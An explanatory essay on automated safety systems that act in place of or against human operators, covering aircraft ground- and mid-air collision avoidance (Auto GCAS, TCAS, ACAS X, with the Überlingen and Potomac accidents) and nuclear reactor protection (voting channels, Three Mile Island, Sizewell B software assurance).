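Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up unless the pilot overrides it, whereas CenterPoint's restoration software in Houston waited for an operator to approve its plan. Auto GCAS can't wait for approval because the pilot may be unconscious. The override is useful when a pilot can see that the map or the sensors are wrong, but a disoriented pilot may feel equally certain and cancel a correct pull-up. With about a second left, there is no time to work out whether the pilot or the computer is right, so Bainbridge's problem of when to disbelieve the computer remains.

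### One hazard and one manoeuvre

The case for Auto GCAS is strong because it waits until the last moment when the aircraft can still escape. Blackouts alone don't show that pilots need it. Popular Science reports eight in the Air Force's 2020 fiscal year, across several types of aircraft. Only two triggered Auto GCAS, and nobody was hurt in any of the eight. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before another pilot's repeated radio calls helped to wake them in time. The student over Arizona heard similar calls and did not recover. Auto GCAS leaves pilots time to wake up or respond, and takes over only when they have not. By then the pilot has almost no chance of recovering unaided, so even a simple manoeuvre is a large improvement.

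That doesn't show that software flies better than a pilot. Auto GCAS predicts one escape path over ground that doesn't move, using a map that engineers can check in advance. It doesn't have to choose a target, weigh several goals or diagnose an unfamiliar fault, and it needs very little information about what the pilot is trying to do. Hobbs and colleagues class it as runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a human or a complex controller and switches to a backup when necessary.

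The single escape path makes the system easier to test, but it can be the wrong path. In a narrow canyon, for example, a turn might clear the terrain when a straight climb would not. Trombetta's *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* describes a version with several escape paths. Having more paths would let the system wait longer before acting, since one blocked path would no longer mean an emergency. But engineers would have to check that the software chooses correctly among them.

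## Collision avoidance between aircraft

Auto GCAS only has to avoid the ground, which is fixed and mapped. When two aircraft are about to collide, both can move, and they may still hit each other if both crews climb. Airliners therefore carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which picks opposite vertical directions for the two aircraft. On many airliners a pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre by hand, so TCAS provides unusually good data on what happens when a person has to carry out a machine's decision.

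Mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the United States to require large aircraft to carry a collision avoidance system (TCAS) that works independently of air traffic control. The requirement for certain commercial aircraft dates to 1993 (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners fell nearly a hundredfold between 1970 and 2025, to about one in 650 million flight hours. Radar, transponders and procedures also improved over those years, so the decline is not due to TCAS alone.

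### How TCAS sends one aircraft up and the other down

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, up to once a second. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. If the two aircraft are converging, TCAS issues a traffic alert, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more.

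The software first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance at the closest point. It then picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation.

Suppose aircraft A and B are both in level flight, 25 seconds from their closest approach, with B 100 feet higher. After the five-second delay and a few seconds of acceleration, a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute would move A by about 460 feet. TCAS chooses a descent because it would put A 560 feet below B, while a climb would put it only 360 feet above. If the required separation is 400 feet, an advisory not to climb would be too weak, because it would leave A only 100 feet below B. A descent steeper than 1,500 feet per minute would be unnecessary.

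B's TCAS must not also choose a descent. Every transponder has a unique address, and the aircraft with the lower address chooses first. If A has the lower address, it sends B the message "Do Not Descend", and B's system then chooses only from upward manoeuvres. If both crews respond, the aircraft pass about 1,000 feet apart. The two systems could do better by sharing all their sensor data and choosing the best pair of manoeuvres, but this would need more communication and computing.

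Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews responded.

### Überlingen

In 2001 the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 followed a controller's instruction instead of their TCAS advisory and came within a few metres of another Japan Airlines jet. The two aircraft carried 677 people, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*.

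On 1 July 2002, a similar conflict over Überlingen, in southern Germany, ended in a collision that killed 71 people. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at the same height. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the two TCAS units issued coordinated advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew continued to follow the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided.

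The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction to descend while the 757 crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. They would have avoided each other if the 757 had stayed level, as the controller's plan required, or if the Tupolev had climbed, as TCAS instructed. TCAS had projected the two flight paths on the assumption that both crews would comply with its instructions, which Katz and colleagues count as a weakness of its design.

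The United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and national authorities then decided that TCAS advisories take precedence over controllers' instructions (Airbus, 2023). Controllers must also stop giving an aircraft separation instructions once they learn that its crew is responding to an advisory.

Giving priority to either TCAS or the controller would have settled which one pilots should obey, but TCAS is the better choice because its units exchange messages directly and update within a second or so. A controller has to speak to each crew over the radio and works from a radar picture that updates more slowly. The controller may also not know about an advisory until a pilot reports it, so a conflicting instruction can still arrive in the first few seconds, in which case the rule requires the pilot to follow TCAS.

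### How often pilots follow the advisories

The most detailed measurements come from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and judged the pilots' responses by two methods.

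Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. This is harsh, because a pilot in level flight who takes five seconds to react and then accelerates normally needs 8.1 seconds in total to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. Method B allows for the reaction time and the aircraft's starting speed. For example, if an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when it receives a climb advisory, Method B accepts a climb of about 150 feet per minute after eight seconds, while Method A requires 1,200.

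| Measure | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, Method A | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Followed, Method B | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak, Method B | 31.4% | 28.4% |

Compliance with advisories to climb or descend never exceeded 33% by either method. Under Method B, about 5% of responses to these advisories were in the wrong direction. Pilots also responded incorrectly to more than half of the reversed or strengthened advisories, which matter most because they are issued when the first manoeuvre is no longer enough.

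Other studies give better figures. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL study in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up warnings. In the experiment described in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A pilot who complies for nearly all of an advisory can therefore still count as a failure under a strict definition.

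A rough calculation shows how much the definition matters. Suppose each crew follows its advisory with probability p, independently of the other, and a crew that doesn't follow gets no benefit. Using the factors of 8 and 62, the remaining risk as a fraction of the risk without TCAS is

p²/62 + 2p(1 − p)/8 + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.55, TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of less than 4. If the weak responses count as full ones, p is about 0.86 and the factor is about 16. Both factors are far below 62. The real reduction could be larger if crews respond more reliably when the danger is obvious. It could also be smaller, because a crew that manoeuvres the wrong way may undo the other crew's correct response, as happened at Überlingen.

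The radar data don't show why pilots didn't comply. Some may have had the other aircraft in sight and considered the advisory a false activation, which is common when pilots are keeping their aircraft apart by eye. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that vertical separation improved when pilots followed the advisories correctly and deteriorated when they did not. A pilot who ignores an advisory that seems needless also can't be sure that the other crew has ignored theirs.

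On some flights TCAS could not issue an advisory. Over 14 days, about 0.6% of 122,068 airline flights spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes with TCAS set to give traffic alerts only, and on 1.4% it was not operating. Michalski and Drozdowski think most of the alert-only cases were crew mistakes. The traffic display still works in that mode, so the mistake is easy to miss.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

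Airbus developed a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot. The aircraft starts to climb or descend within three to five seconds of an advisory, and the crew monitors it. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* explains that the autopilot aims for 200 feet per minute more than the advisory requires, which makes the response easier for the crew to monitor. All A350s and A380s have the function, as do A320-family aircraft built since February 2017 and A330s built since April 2012. About a third of the A320 and A330 fleets were using it in September 2021.

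SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from the European air traffic research programme, supports automating the response because pilots often do not react as TCAS expects, which reduces the system's safety benefit and disrupts air traffic control. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, also sees the function as a way to avoid overreactions and manoeuvres in the wrong direction. It also wants pilots to be able to fly the advisory by hand, with guidance on their displays.

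Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic responses increased the share of runs with full compliance, but compliance dropped sharply in crossing climbs, in which the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. A crossing climb may look wrong to a pilot because it starts by moving towards the threat. If pilots were disconnecting the autopilot for that reason, better training might help, whereas a fault in the automatic response would need an engineering fix. The researchers' training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

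European radar data could provide a stronger test. Michalski and Drozdowski found little difference between most aircraft types, but they grouped all A320-family aircraft together. Comparing A320s with and without the automatic function in the same airspace would show how much it improves compliance, although airlines that choose the function may also train their crews differently.

### ACAS X and its table of costs

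TCAS runs on many if-then rules. As air traffic grew, it produced more needless advisories, and engineers found it hard to predict how changing one rule would affect safety and alert rates. In the 2000s researchers proposed calculating the best response from a probabilistic model instead. That work led to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began supporting around 2010.

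ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. For vertical advisories, the state has five parts: the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally. Reducing the horizontal motion to a single time keeps the lookup table manageable. If the three vertical quantities had 30 possible values each, the time had 40 and the previous advisory had 10, there would be about 11 million states. One more quantity with 30 values would raise that to more than 300 million.

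The model gives the other aircraft random vertical accelerations and the pilot a random delay in responding. Designers assign a large cost to a collision and smaller costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. With t steps left, the expected cost of action a is

Q(s, a, t) = c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, t − 1)

Here c(a) is the cost of issuing the advisory, P is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and V is the cost of the best action available in s′. At t = 0, V is the collision cost if the aircraft are too close and zero otherwise. The computer calculates Q for every action, records the lowest value as V(s, t), and moves one step further back.

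A small invented example shows the effect. The height difference between two aircraft is measured in levels. They collide if they are zero levels apart at the end, which carries a penalty of 1,000. Each advisory carries a penalty of 10. If your aircraft is above the other one and gets no advisory, the gap shrinks by one level with probability 0.2, stays the same with probability 0.6 and grows by one level with probability 0.2. A climb advisory changes these probabilities to 0.05, 0.3 and 0.65.

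| Steps left | Levels apart | Cost of no advisory | Cost of climbing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60 | Climb |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | No advisory |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 × 60 = 12 | 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 13 | No advisory |

With two steps left, the best choice is to wait, because the system can still issue a climb advisory if the gap shrinks. If it could act only once, it would issue the advisory immediately, because waiting would leave a 4% chance of a collision and an expected penalty of 40, compared with 20 for climbing. Calculating backwards therefore avoids some needless advisories while still accounting for the collision risk. Auto GCAS also waits, but it predicts one escape path, whereas ACAS X weights the possible outcomes by their probability.

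In flight, ACAS X looks up the cost of each action in the stored table and chooses the action with the lowest cost. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages the costs over the possible positions of the other aircraft. In the example, suppose one step remains and the other aircraft is one level away, with an estimated 70% probability of being below. Climbing has a cost of 60 if the other aircraft is below and 660 if it is above, for an average of 240. Doing nothing has a cost of 200 in both cases, so the system waits. If the probability rises to 90%, the average cost of climbing falls to 120, so the system climbs.

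ACAS X adds penalties during the lookup. A large penalty rules out any manoeuvre that conflicts with a message from the other aircraft, and others discourage descents near the ground. It uses the same coordination messages as TCAS, so the two systems can work together. When several aircraft are nearby, it finds each action's worst result against any one of them and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad.

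ACAS X lies between fixed-rule automation and a learned controller. Engineers chose the model and the penalties, and a computer used them to calculate a table of decisions. The table doesn't change in flight, and anyone can look up a particular entry, but no engineer wrote down why each entry is right.

### Simulated encounters and flight tests

To test ACAS X, researchers modeled how aircraft behave when they come close to each other, using nine months of radar tracks from across much of the continental United States. The models preserve relationships such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. A simulator can use the models to generate any number of realistic encounters and run them with and without ACAS X.

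The main result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system ÷ probability without it

A near collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. If the factors for TCAS applied equally to near collisions, the risk ratios would be about 0.12 with one aircraft equipped and 0.016 with both.

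Near collisions are so rare that most runs of an ordinary simulation would contain none. If the probability is one in a billion, even billions of simulated encounters produce only a handful. Researchers therefore generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then give each one less weight in the result. This works only if the model represents both encounters and pilots accurately. A simulated pilot who always responds after five seconds is much more reliable than the pilots in the European radar data.

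*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites FAA simulations in which ACAS Xa, the version for large aeroplanes, improved safety by 20% over TCAS and issued 65% fewer alerts. The reduction in alerts could matter more than it seems, because pilots may be more willing to follow advisories if few are unnecessary. The simulations can't test this unless the simulated pilots' behaviour depends on how often the system has been wrong.

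Averages can also hide unusual failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near collision. Researchers used this method to test prototypes of ACAS X. The learning program did not control any aircraft. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist.

Flight tests covered far fewer encounters but involved real pilots and equipment. Two major tests of ACAS Xa included 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance problems and gave engineers data to correct their simulators. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months in ordinary traffic across the United States, and their flights led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software. The scripted flights kept the aircraft safely apart, so they could not measure the risk of collision directly.

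The designers spent 15 months adjusting ACAS X, repeatedly changing the penalties and rerunning the simulations. The penalties represent a judgement about how many needless advisories are worth accepting to prevent one collision, so regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations had an interest in the result.

### Proofs about individual advisories

In an early formal proof about ACAS X, each aircraft is a flat cylinder and the encounter is viewed from the side. The proof gives the conditions under which an advisory would keep the two cylinders apart.

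Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. With a five-second delay and normal acceleration, that aircraft needs about 10.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. If 100 feet is enough separation, the advisory is safe whenever the aircraft are more than 10.6 seconds from being dangerously close horizontally. A proof gives such a boundary for every combination of heights and speeds, and engineers can then compare the table with that boundary.

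Comparing the safe regions with a development version of the table exposed counterexamples, encounters where the advisory was not safe according to the theorem. Some may be less serious than they look, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an advisory a moment later. But the pilot must then follow the changed advisory, and European crews responded incorrectly to most reversed and strengthened advisories.

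The early proof also assumed that the other aircraft kept a constant velocity. In the example, if the other aircraft began climbing at 600 feet per minute as soon as the advisory appeared, it would gain about 106 feet in 10.6 seconds, and the two would again be at nearly the same height. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addresses this by treating the encounter as a game in which a safe response must work against the other aircraft's possible moves.

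The early proof took hundreds of hours of human effort with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). The paper's method automatically derives the boundary of the unsafe region from the aircraft's path and shape.

Researchers also tried compressing the ACAS X tables into neural networks, which take up less memory. A network only approximates the costs, and small errors can change the advice. In the worked example, waiting has a cost of 12 and climbing has a cost of 13, so a network that overestimated the cost of waiting by 2 would issue a needless advisory. Checking these networks became one of the first uses of neural-network verification. A verification tool can check, for instance, that the network always chooses an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the other is below. The check covers every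 such state, but someone first has to decide which properties matter. The ACAS Xa standard uses the table, so certifying it did not require certifying a neural network.

### Certified but not yet in service

RTCA, the US body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The FAA has approved the standard for ACAS Xa, and Europe recognised it in its rules in March 2025. Boeing and Airbus had been unwilling to install a system that could not be certified for European airspace.

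No ACAS Xa system was in operational service when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. The FAA has not certified new TCAS designs since March 2022, but manufacturers can keep producing existing ones indefinitely, and no rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa. The standard for ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, was still a draft. The evidence for ACAS X therefore comes from simulations, proofs and trials, whereas the evidence for TCAS includes decades of airline service.

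### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an American Eagle regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Only the jet had TCAS. The system can issue an advisory against an aircraft that has only a suitable transponder, as the helicopter did, but the jet was too low for it to do so.

TCAS blocks all resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. The jet's crew received only a traffic alert, about 19 seconds before the collision. The alert consisted of the words "Traffic, traffic", with no direction, and pilots learn not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone.

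The FAA estimates that it takes about 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft, decide on a response and complete it. That left the crew roughly 6.5 seconds to find the helicopter, at night and during a demanding approach. The investigators think the crew probably did not make a focused search. They also asked five of the airline's pilots at what height TCAS stops issuing advisories, and only one knew.

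TCAS worked as designed, so it would have passed verification. The problem was validation, because part of the reason for the height limits no longer applied. Designers set them partly because aircraft waiting on the ground were triggering advisories for aircraft about to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limits.

At the investigators' request, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment, running each case at least 100 times with varied sensor errors.

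| Equipment and lowest height for advisories | Result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, current limits | Traffic alert 8 seconds earlier, but no advisory |
| TCAS on the jet, 300 feet | Risk of a near collision more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS on the jet with current limits | Risk more than 50% lower |

Simply replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would therefore have given the jet's crew more warning but no instruction to climb or descend. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, told an NTSB hearing the same thing, according to FlightGlobal. The lower height limit made a larger difference than the change of system, and ACAS Xa benefited more from it than TCAS did.

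These figures assume that pilots obey every advisory within five seconds. The NTSB thinks the jet's crew would probably have obeyed, because their airline trained them to follow advisories even against a controller's instructions. The European compliance figures are less reassuring. The simulation also tested only one encounter, which was known to end in a collision, so it could not measure how many needless advisories a lower limit would cause.

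That number could be large near this airport. Aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. If a lower limit turned one in 20 of those passes into an advisory, it would add about 20 advisories a month, compared with the 15 a month already recorded within ten nautical miles. Each extra advisory could interrupt a landing when the crew has little height to spare.

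Giving crews information earlier might help without adding abrupt manoeuvres. Most aircraft in busy US airspace must broadcast their position using a system called ADS-B, but they don't have to receive other aircraft's broadcasts. In another simulation, a receiver with spoken alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 and 35 seconds before the collision and told them where to look. The helicopter was not broadcasting by ADS-B, but ground stations could have relayed its position from radar. The crew would still have had to find the helicopter and decide what to do, but they would have had much more time than TCAS gave them.

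The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and study whether the height limits can safely be lowered. It also wants ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the standard is ready, and ADS-B receivers wherever aircraft must broadcast. In September 2026 the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including the FAA's position on requiring the receivers (Ryan 2026, *NTSB*).

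## Automatic shutdown of nuclear reactors

A reactor protection system acts without an operator, whereas TCAS usually relies on a pilot to carry out its instructions. When sensors show that the reactor is moving outside its safe operating limits, the system stops the chain reaction within seconds. Regulators also specify how long the plant must then remain safe without operator action.

### Sensors, votes and falling rods

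In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the protection system opens breakers that cut the current to the magnets, and the rods fall in under their own weight. A power cut also releases the rods, so it causes an unnecessary shutdown rather than preventing a needed one. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls for this "fail-safe" behaviour wherever designers can achieve it.

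A vote usually decides whether the breakers open. Four separate channels, each with its own sensors, monitor the same quantities, and the reactor shuts down if any two signal for a shutdown. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* describes this layout at Britain's only pressurised water reactor, where the channels are called guardlines. They measure the reactor's power in two ways, from the neutrons directly and from the radioactive nitrogen that neutrons create in the cooling water, so an error that affects one kind of measurement is less likely to hide a fault.

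Suppose each channel has a probability p of 1% of staying silent when the reactor needs to shut down. With two-out-of-four voting, the system misses the emergency only if at least three channels stay silent:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 0.000004

Suppose each channel also has a 1% chance, at a given moment, of wrongly demanding a shutdown. Two wrong demands are enough to cause a false activation, so its probability is about 0.0006. The table compares this with other voting rules.

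| Channels needed | Missed activation | False activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

With two channels, engineers can reduce one kind of failure only by increasing the other. Four channels reduce both kinds of failure compared with a single channel. They also let staff take one channel out for testing, which leaves a two-out-of-three vote.

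These figures all assume that the channels fail independently. If one in twenty silent failures came from a cause that affects all four channels at once, such as a wrong calibration or a software error, the chance of a missed activation would be about 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. That is more than 100 times the figure in the table, and adding four more identical channels would barely reduce it. ONR therefore treats shared failures, rather than the number of duplicate parts, as the limit on a system's reliability. It accepts claims of high reliability only if the designers have also used different technologies or kept equipment apart.

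### Thirty minutes without operators

ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) tells inspectors to expect automatic protection against any fast-acting fault. The plant should need no human help for about 30 minutes. An operator may well close a valve after ten minutes, but the designers can't count on that when they calculate whether the plant would survive the fault. For example, they might have to fit a larger water tank so that nobody needs to switch to another supply early on.

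WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, also uses 30 minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. Japan has traditionally used 10 minutes. The US industry standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times that depend on how often the event is likely to happen and how many controls the operator has to operate.

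ONR currently counts the 30 minutes from when the plant alerts the operators, while WENRA counts from the start of the fault. If an alarm sounds four minutes into a fault, a British plant must therefore cope without operator action for 34 minutes, compared with 30 under WENRA's rule. ONR's 2026 draft also counts from the start of the fault.

For example, a plant might need a second water supply within 45 minutes of the alarm, and connecting it from the control room might take eight minutes. The analysis can assume that the crew starts at 30 minutes and finishes at 38, seven minutes before the deadline. But if a worker has to receive the instruction, walk for ten minutes and turn a valve by hand for eight, the job will finish after 48 minutes at the earliest, which is too late. The designers would then have to automate the valve or give the plant more water.

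The 30-minute rule rests on a judgement that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency starts, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. The concern is therefore wrong actions as much as slow ones. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would differ for every plant and fault. The guide allows exceptions where the choice is simple. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm can be expected to stop the crane in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already at the controls and stopping is always the right response.

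The best-known numbers on diagnosis come from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. They estimated the chance that a control-room crew would fail to diagnose a single abnormal event at 1 in 10 after 10 minutes, 1 in 100 after 20 and 1 in 1,000 after 30. These figures fit the 30-minute rule well, but they came largely from expert judgement rather than counts of real emergencies. They support giving people more time but don't establish that 30 minutes is the right amount.

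ONR still wants operators to be able to start a safety system early, and to step in if it fails to work properly. But they should not be able to turn off or reduce a working system while the protection signal still requires it.

### Three Mile Island

Operators at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, were able to do that on 28 March 1979. The main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the protection system dropped the control rods within about eight seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it. After about two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started high-pressure pumps that injected more water.

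The crew saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They had been trained not to let this tank fill completely, because without a cushion of steam the pressure becomes hard to control. At about four and a half minutes they switched off one injection pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. But the reactor was losing water, and steam forming elsewhere in the system was helping to raise the pressuriser level.

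No instrument showed the water level around the core. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The crew stopped the leak after two hours and 22 minutes by closing a backup valve, soon after a supervisor arrived for the next shift, but about half the core melted.

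A commission appointed by President Carter and led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the injection running. It also blamed training that had not prepared them for this kind of leak, confusing procedures, and a control room badly designed for an emergency. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the injection. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had called for clearer instructions, which never reached Three Mile Island. A separate inquiry for the NRC, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also found that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management, not hardware.

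The operators at Three Mile Island were allowed to reduce the injection of coolant but had no reliable test of when it was safe. Within days of the accident, the NRC told operators of similar plants to keep injecting until the coolant was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point. Operators still made the decision, but they now had to base it on a measurement that would have warned the Three Mile Island crew.

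The accident is good evidence for automatic injection, since the system correctly started injecting water after two minutes and operators reversed this less than three minutes later. It is weaker evidence for leaving everything to automation. The emergency pumps for the steam generators also started automatically, but they delivered no water because someone had left a valve closed on each of the two supply lines. Because both lines had the same fault, the duplicate equipment didn't help until an operator noticed the problem after eight minutes. No automatic device closed the backup valve to stop the leak either. One accident also can't show how often operators are right to stop an injection, because the cases where they are right rarely lead to an inquiry.

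After the rods drop, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6% of full power initially and about 1% an hour later. Operators may need to cool the core for days, using whatever pumps and water supplies still work. More combinations of failures become possible as time passes, so it is harder to write a fixed response in advance, but the crew has longer to diagnose the problem and call in help. This is why regulators automate the first phase and leave people responsible for the later one. IAEA requirements quoted by ONR allow manual action when there is enough time, provided the designers also assess how an operator's mistake could make matters worse.

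### How Sizewell B's software won approval

Sizewell B, in Suffolk, was designed in the 1980s and began operating in the mid-1990s. Its main protection system runs on software, which is a problem for the voting calculation because all four channels can fail in the same emergency if they contain the same programming error. ONR's guide to computer-based safety systems also warns that traditional ways of assessing reliability don't suit such complex technology. Engineers can measure how often worn relays fail, but a programming error has no effect until the particular inputs that trigger it arrive.

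In 1991 the UK's nuclear inspectors refused to let the system operate until the owner, Nuclear Electric, produced an acceptable safety case. According to the UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, the inspectors wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and thorough testing from the prototype onwards.

Part of the independent assessment used static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, describes using it on software that engineers had already written. The analysts used a set of tools called MALPAS to trace the possible paths through the code, work out how each output depended on the inputs, and compare the result with the specification. This method can find errors on paths that no test followed, but not mistakes in the specification itself,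 such as the wrong temperature limit.

Analysts read the source code, but the processor runs a translated version stored in memory chips, and the translation could introduce errors. Ward cites work by two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, on demonstrating that the chips' contents were equivalent to the source code.

Nuclear Electric also tested the running system with tens of thousands of simulated emergencies. A program varied the details of each at random, and engineers compared the system's response with a separate model's prediction. Random variation helps because programmers tend to test the cases they have already thought of. If the simulated emergencies occur in realistic proportions, engineers can also use the results to estimate reliability, although showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes several thousand tests without a failure. REF 2021, the UK's assessment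 of university research, credits a group at the University of Bristol with developing this statistical approach for nuclear software.

Nuclear Electric originally aimed for no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but the final safety case used a weaker figure for the software, one in 1,000. This happens to match Swain and Guttmann's estimate for a crew with 30 minutes to diagnose a fault. The software achieves that rate in seconds, when the same crew would almost certainly not have finished its diagnosis.

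The inspectors could accept this modest figure because Sizewell B has a second protection system, which uses simpler, hard-wired magnetic logic and no software. If each system failed independently once in 1,000 demands, both would fail together once in a million. They are unlikely to be fully independent, since an emergency that is hard for one system to detect may also be hard for the other. If the second system failed in 1 of every 50 cases that defeated the first, both would fail together once in 50,000 demands. That is still 50 times less often than the software alone would fail, and nobody has to prove that the software is nearly perfect.

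British regulators have kept to much the same approach. For the UK EPR, a later reactor design, ONR asked for justified reliability figures for the protection systems, separately and in combination, and for a programme that included statistical testing and static analysis. Two EPRs are under construction at Hinkley Point C, in Somerset. *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that the engineering firm Atkins planned to use MALPAS there for its largest formal proof yet. ONR (2024) reports that functional tests of the protection system were under way in Germany. Research done for ONR, and published by it, found that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

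### What regulators said about machine learning in 2025 and 2026

Existing protection systems run on fixed rules. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) put AI-based protection algorithms in their most demanding category, because a failure could seriously affect safety and people may not have time to check the output. They warned that some uses would be very hard to justify, and said the simplest technology that does the job is often best.

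Their later statements are more detailed but no more permissive. IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, calls regulatory requirements for AI "nascent". It suggests that a system meant to run by itself could first advise operators while the plant runs as usual, then act under supervision, and only later act alone. This staged approach would suit routine control better than emergency shutdown because, as with FLISR, a trial during ordinary operation is a poor test of how the system handles rare faults.

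Two reports that the consultancy Adelard wrote for the British regulator in March 2026 explain why the Sizewell B approach doesn't transfer easily to AI systems. According to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the main difficulties are that AI systems generally lack a specification of their expected behaviour and that their decisions are opaque. Static analysis compared the Sizewell B code with a specification, but there may be no complete specification for a trained network. Testing has a similar problem, since someone needs to know the right answer in each case. Adelard also considers it probably infeasible to justify a system that keeps learning during operation, because every possible change in its behaviour would have to be safe.

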